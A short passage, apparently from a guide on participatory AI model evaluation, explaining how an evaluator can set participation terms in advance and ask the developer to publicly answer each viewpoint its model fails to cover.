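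An evaluator can settle most terms of participation before recruiting anyone. In a short agreement, the evaluator could let participants withdraw a viewpoint until publication, promise to send them the results, and specify who may reuse the list of viewpoints. The evaluator can also ask the developer to commit to responding publicly to each viewpoint its model fails to cover, either by changing the model or by explaining why not. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should tell people before they decide whether to take part.
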